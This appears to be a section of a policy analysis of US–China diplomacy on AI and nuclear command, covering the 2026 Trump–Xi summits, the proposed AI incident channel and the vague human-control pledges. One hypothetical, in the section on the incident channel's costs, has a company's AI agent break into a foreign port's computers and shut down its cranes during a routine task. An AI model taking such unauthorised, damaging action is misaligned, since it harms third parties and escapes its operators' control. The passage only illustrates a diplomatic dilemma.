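*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, concludes that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. It reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found that American, Chinese and Russian writers on the subject all see uses for AI in early warning, in supporting command decisions and in targeting. Discussion of possible uses does not prove that a programme exists, but it suggests why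 these governments would be warier of a rule about the whole command system than of one about the final decision.

Suppose the Pentagon installs a model that combines satellite and radar data into one estimate of whether an attack is real. The Lima sentence doesn't apply to this model. Under the 2022 promise, American officials can decide for themselves whether combining the data is a critical action, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Under the resolution, a Mexican diplomat can ask at the next session how people control and oversee the model, and the American delegate has to describe a secret system or decline to answer. An American official could believe in human control and still vote against the resolution to avoid being asked.

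The nuclear powers probably disliked having to answer to other countries for their entire command systems, an objection partly to the substance and partly to the forum. This objection has little to do with rivalry between Washington and Beijing, since the United States voted with Russia and the main division was between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The vote is therefore poor evidence about whether the US and Chinese governments can keep AI risks separate from their other disputes. It is better evidence of how far their promise went, because neither supported a version of human control that covered more of the launch process and called for published policies.

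### China's white paper

In November 2025, between the two votes, China published a white paper on arms control. The government presented it as a comprehensive account of its policies, including its position on "emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace, and artificial intelligence". In a sentence quoted by the Arms Control Association, the government wrote that people must take ultimate responsibility and that governments must ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

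In some ways the white paper goes beyond the Lima statement. It covers weapons systems, not just the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it could apply to conventional weapons and to what happens after a leader gives an order. If China's nuclear missiles count as "relevant" systems, software that fired them without a crew would be harder to reconcile with the white paper than with the Lima statement. China also published the white paper by itself, whereas the Lima statement came from a meeting with an American president who badly wanted one.

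But the sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and Beijing can decide which systems are "relevant". A weapon that acts by itself while an officer watches might count as under human control. The stated purpose, preventing unauthorized actions, would not clearly exclude a system like Perimeter, because the leadership itself had to switch it on. The Lima affirmation is also vague about such a system, but it at least says that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

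The Arms Control Association's factsheet collects each nuclear power's promises on this subject, and it quotes nothing more specific from the white paper. Beijing may have thought that the Lima sentence already covered nuclear weapons, or it may have preferred a general principle that it could apply to everyone's weapons without inviting questions about its own missiles. The white paper's sentence falls short of what Mexico was asking for that same month, a published national policy that explicitly covered nuclear command systems that use AI.

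## 2026: talks resume and the promise is widened

The Trump administration reaffirmed the American commitment in 2026. In February the Pentagon told The Washington Post that a human stays in the loop on nuclear use, and the United States repeated the commitment in its report to that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both statements concerned only US forces, and the United States had made the same commitment in 2022, so they show little except that the policy had lasted into Trump's second year back in office.

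A new commitment shared with China would be more informative. AI came up each time Trump and Xi met in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action. That sounds much broader than the promise made in Lima.

### Beijing in May

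Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, which Fudan University (2026) describes as the first trip there by an American president in nine years. Alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic, had pushed AI up the agenda, and there was talk of a channel between the two governments to deal with it. The leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. During the transition, Sullivan had urged Trump's team to take up such a dialogue, and the new administration did so about sixteen months after taking office.

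Most of the summit was about other things. According to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), Xi asked whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war. He also promoted a new slogan, a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This probably isn't a nuclear commitment, although nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes the phrase as a new Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, covering politics and economics as much as the military balance.

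The White House adopted the slogan in a fact sheet on 17 May. It also claimed there that the two presidents had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim.

Analysts differed over how much the summit had achieved. Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had moved the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and no change in strategic competition. It predicted that future talks would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. This is roughly what believers in separability expect, since they claim only that rivals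 can limit some dangers while the rivalry continues.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests that Beijing, with economic trouble at home, wanted to extend the trade truce, buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. If so, China may have agreed to talk about AI partly to keep Washington cooperative on trade. The AI dialogue would then depend on the wider rivalry, and might end when it no longer helped Beijing.

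### The offer of an incident channel

The dialogue took months to arrange. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments would hold their first AI talks under Trump before Xi's visit on 24 September. They planned to discuss the risks of their most advanced models.

Beijing attended the talks even though Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of them. According to Asia Times, they believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, which it did in November. Similar distrust had slowed the Lima negotiations.

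On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal, but Beijing accepted it by the end of that week.

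That was much faster than in 2023 and 2024. Beijing never gave a substantive answer to the Biden administration's proposal that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, and the single sentence agreed in Lima took about a year. The United States had strained the 2024 Geneva talks by refusing to discuss chips, but this time it left chips out and got an agreement within days.

This is some of the better evidence for separability so far, though there are two reasons not to make too much of it. First, a warning about a misbehaving AI model reveals much less than a warning about a missile test, so Beijing had less to hide. Second, the incident channel was part of a large package. At the same summit, the two governments endorsed an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended the results of earlier trade talks, so a Chinese official who disliked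 the AI proposal would still have had good reasons not to disrupt the summit over it.

### Washington in September

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump held their main talks on the 24th. Both governments published lists of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the American list, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to that passage, the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", would hold the next exchange by November, and would establish a channel for incidents.

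"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. He thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list published by Xinhua, uses "AI". Otherwise the two passages match closely. The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

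The difference in terms hardly matters for a general exchange of views, but it could cause trouble if the two governments ever write something more precise. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese lawyer could argue that an American promise about SI covers only such systems, and an American could reply that SI is the president's word for all AI.

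Neither passage names nuclear weapons, and neither does the Chinese account of the talks themselves, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026). In it, Xi calls for the two countries to continue their AI dialogue and prevent misuse of the technology together, and adds that humans must keep control of it (要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控). In the same few sentences, he also wants them to develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. This is probably an indirect complaint about export controls on chips, which Washington may have kept off the AI agenda. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

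According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum does not directly concern AI, but it could matter more for nuclear safety than anything in the AI passage, because a general who suspects a false alarm needs somebody to call. So far the two sides have only agreed to conclude it, and a crisis line works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China turned down a call between the two defence chiefs.

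CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, introduces the meeting as the launch of the AI dialogue and lists technology competition among the issues the meeting left unresolved.

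### What the incident channel might cost

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. He also notes that the plan doesn't make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

Suppose an American company's AI agent, while doing a routine task, breaks into a Chinese port's computers and shuts down its cranes. The company notices within an hour. If Washington reports this at once, Beijing learns that the attack was an accident and has less reason to retaliate. But it also learns that an American company lost control of its model, and perhaps how the model got in. If Washington keeps quiet, Beijing may never find out who did it. Beijing would face the same choice if a Chinese model shut down the cranes at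 an American port.

Neither government faces a choice like this under the Lima statement. A government would give up almost nothing by setting up the channel, but it would give up something each time it used the channel, rather like the instalment costs that Quek includes among costly signals. If it reported an embarrassing accident before its rival found out, it would give real evidence that it can put this kind of risk ahead of the rivalry.

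The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, covers a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in which Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel. He wanted them to show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership.

The November round of the dialogue is also somewhat unclear. Yonhap took the promised "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If that is right, the dialogue may so far consist mostly of what the leaders and their trade negotiators say about AI between other subjects. They can agree on a one-sentence statement that way, but it is hard to see how they could agree on a definition of an incident.

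### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent described the result the next day on CNBC, an American business channel, in remarks reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip but did not mention nuclear weapons.

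The Chinese accounts do not confirm it. In the English version of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention armed forces, weapons or nuclear launches. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two men, although it does report that they agreed on an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship.

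The fuller Chinese text, by Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". There is still no sentence about military AI, even though this copy appeared on the Chinese armed forces' own news site. The officials whom Yang and Wang name as present include the foreign minister and the vice-premier in charge of trade, but no soldier. (Their list ends with "and others", so this is weak evidence.)

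Xi had already made a similar general remark about human control in September. The Chinese text does not record him making any new commitment in Shenzhen about military AI.

Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. An American official who wanted an achievement to announce could easily hear "AI must always remain under human control" as a promise about weapons. The May fact sheet supports this suspicion, because in it the Americans also claimed agreements that the Chinese did not affirm.

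But the two presidents may really have discussed military AI in Shenzhen, and Beijing may have chosen not to publicise it. Beijing has acknowledged subjects late before. It did not affirm the American claim about Iran in May, but its own list in September included a softer version, an agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. In Lima, the first Chinese readout left out military AI, but the spokesperson's summary added it a few hours later.

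Beijing probably doesn't object to the principle. It wrote in its November 2025 white paper that all "relevant" weapons systems must be under human control, which is closer to Bessent's claim than anything in its account of Shenzhen. It could have backed him up by repeating that year-old sentence. Most likely, the two men did say something to each other about keeping AI under control, and Bessent put it more sharply than Xi had. For now, the claim that they agreed about military operations rests on one American official.

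### How wide the new promise is

More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" but does not describe them. Bessent's wording also varied. He first said "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and later settled on "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". "Major" and "involved" have no public definitions.

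The same attack can satisfy one version and break another. Suppose an admiral sends 500 drones into the Taiwan Strait with orders to sink landing ships. The enemy jams their radio links, so they pick their own targets and hit forty ships. This satisfies the third version, because a human launched the operation, but breaks the first, because no human had any part in choosing the forty ships. Both countries would surely prefer the third version, because jamming is one of the main reasons for building drones that can choose their own targets.

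Bessent's first phrase covers a warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, though a sailor who is watching the screen and could switch the gun off may count as "involved". His later phrases don't cover the gun, because nobody would call one burst of fire a major military action.

The same weakness affects nuclear launches. A nuclear strike is a major military action on any definition, so Bessent's promise covers it without naming it. But a president who watches a computer's countdown and fails to cancel it is arguably involved, and so are the generals who switched on a system like Perimeter. The Lima sentence requires human control over the decision, which is much more than involvement. It also applies to any machine, however crude, whereas Bessent's first two phrases concern only SI. The Shenzhen promise therefore covers many more weapons than the Lima one but requires less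 of the people in charge of them. It neither cancels nor strengthens the Lima sentence.

The Shenzhen promise is clearly weaker in form than the Lima one. In Lima the two governments published the same thirteen words on the same day, and the national security adviser who had negotiated them answered questions about them. For Shenzhen there is only a television interview with a finance minister on one side and a general remark about AI on the other. Nobody can check a promise unless both sides have published its wording, and a later American president could reasonably ask whether Xi ever made this one.

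How much the promise restricts either military depends on how its terms are defined. If it only requires a person to decide to start a large operation, both governments again gave up something they did not want, since such operations take thousands of people weeks to prepare and neither military has shown any wish to let software begin one. If it requires a person to approve every target, they would have to abandon a whole class of weapons or accept that these stop working when the enemy jams them. The Pentagon has never accepted such a rule for its conventional weapons, and China defines the autonomous weapons it would ban so narrowly that almost nothing meets the definition. If either government had agreed to the strict version, its armed forces would presumably have objected.

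### Chips in the same week

On Monday 16 November, two years to the day after the Lima meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. According to Reuters, the new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met three days later.

Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, losing access to American chips could do real damage. The US government was trying to hold back Chinese AI in the same week that its president discussed the technology with Xi.

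Xi still went ahead with the meeting and called for more cooperation on AI safety. In July 2024 Beijing had suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in Lima Xi had attacked the chip controls in front of journalists. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain no complaint about chips, only a request that the two sides address each other's economic concerns. Shenzhen was a harder test than Lima because the dispute was about AI itself and the new restriction was three days old.

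It is not a clean test, however, because Xi had other reasons to avoid a public row. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and a row with his most important guest would have spoiled it. He was also waiting for a tariff deal. Reuters expected a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, to settle the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Beijing also may not have minded the new limits much. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own chips. The commentators cited by Asia Times had argued that more restrictions would only speed up that effort.

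### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for supremacy would not affect it.

He is probably right if the promise is read loosely, as a ban on letting software start a major operation. A government that would never allow that has no reason to change its mind because its rival is ahead in chips. But such a promise is as weak a test of separability as the one in Lima. He is wrong if the promise is strict and requires a human decision for every target. Drones that need no permission can fight faster and keep fighting under jamming, so a country that kept the strict promise would give its rival an advantage.

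Bessent also undercut his own claim in the same interview, when he argued that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Cyberattacks by AI are one of the risks that experts most want the two governments to discuss, and the incident channel exists partly to prevent misunderstandings about them. Yet Bessent seems to treat hacking as part of the rivalry with China, even though he believes the risk of AI launching major operations is separate from it.

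This view is not absurd and may accurately describe American policy, but it means that his remark cannot support a general claim about AI risk. Berkowitz similarly observes that the September agreement came from a president who has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view", and he and Reuters expected it to deal mostly with trade. Even a one-sentence statement from China about military AI would do more to confirm the Shenzhen promise than another American interview.
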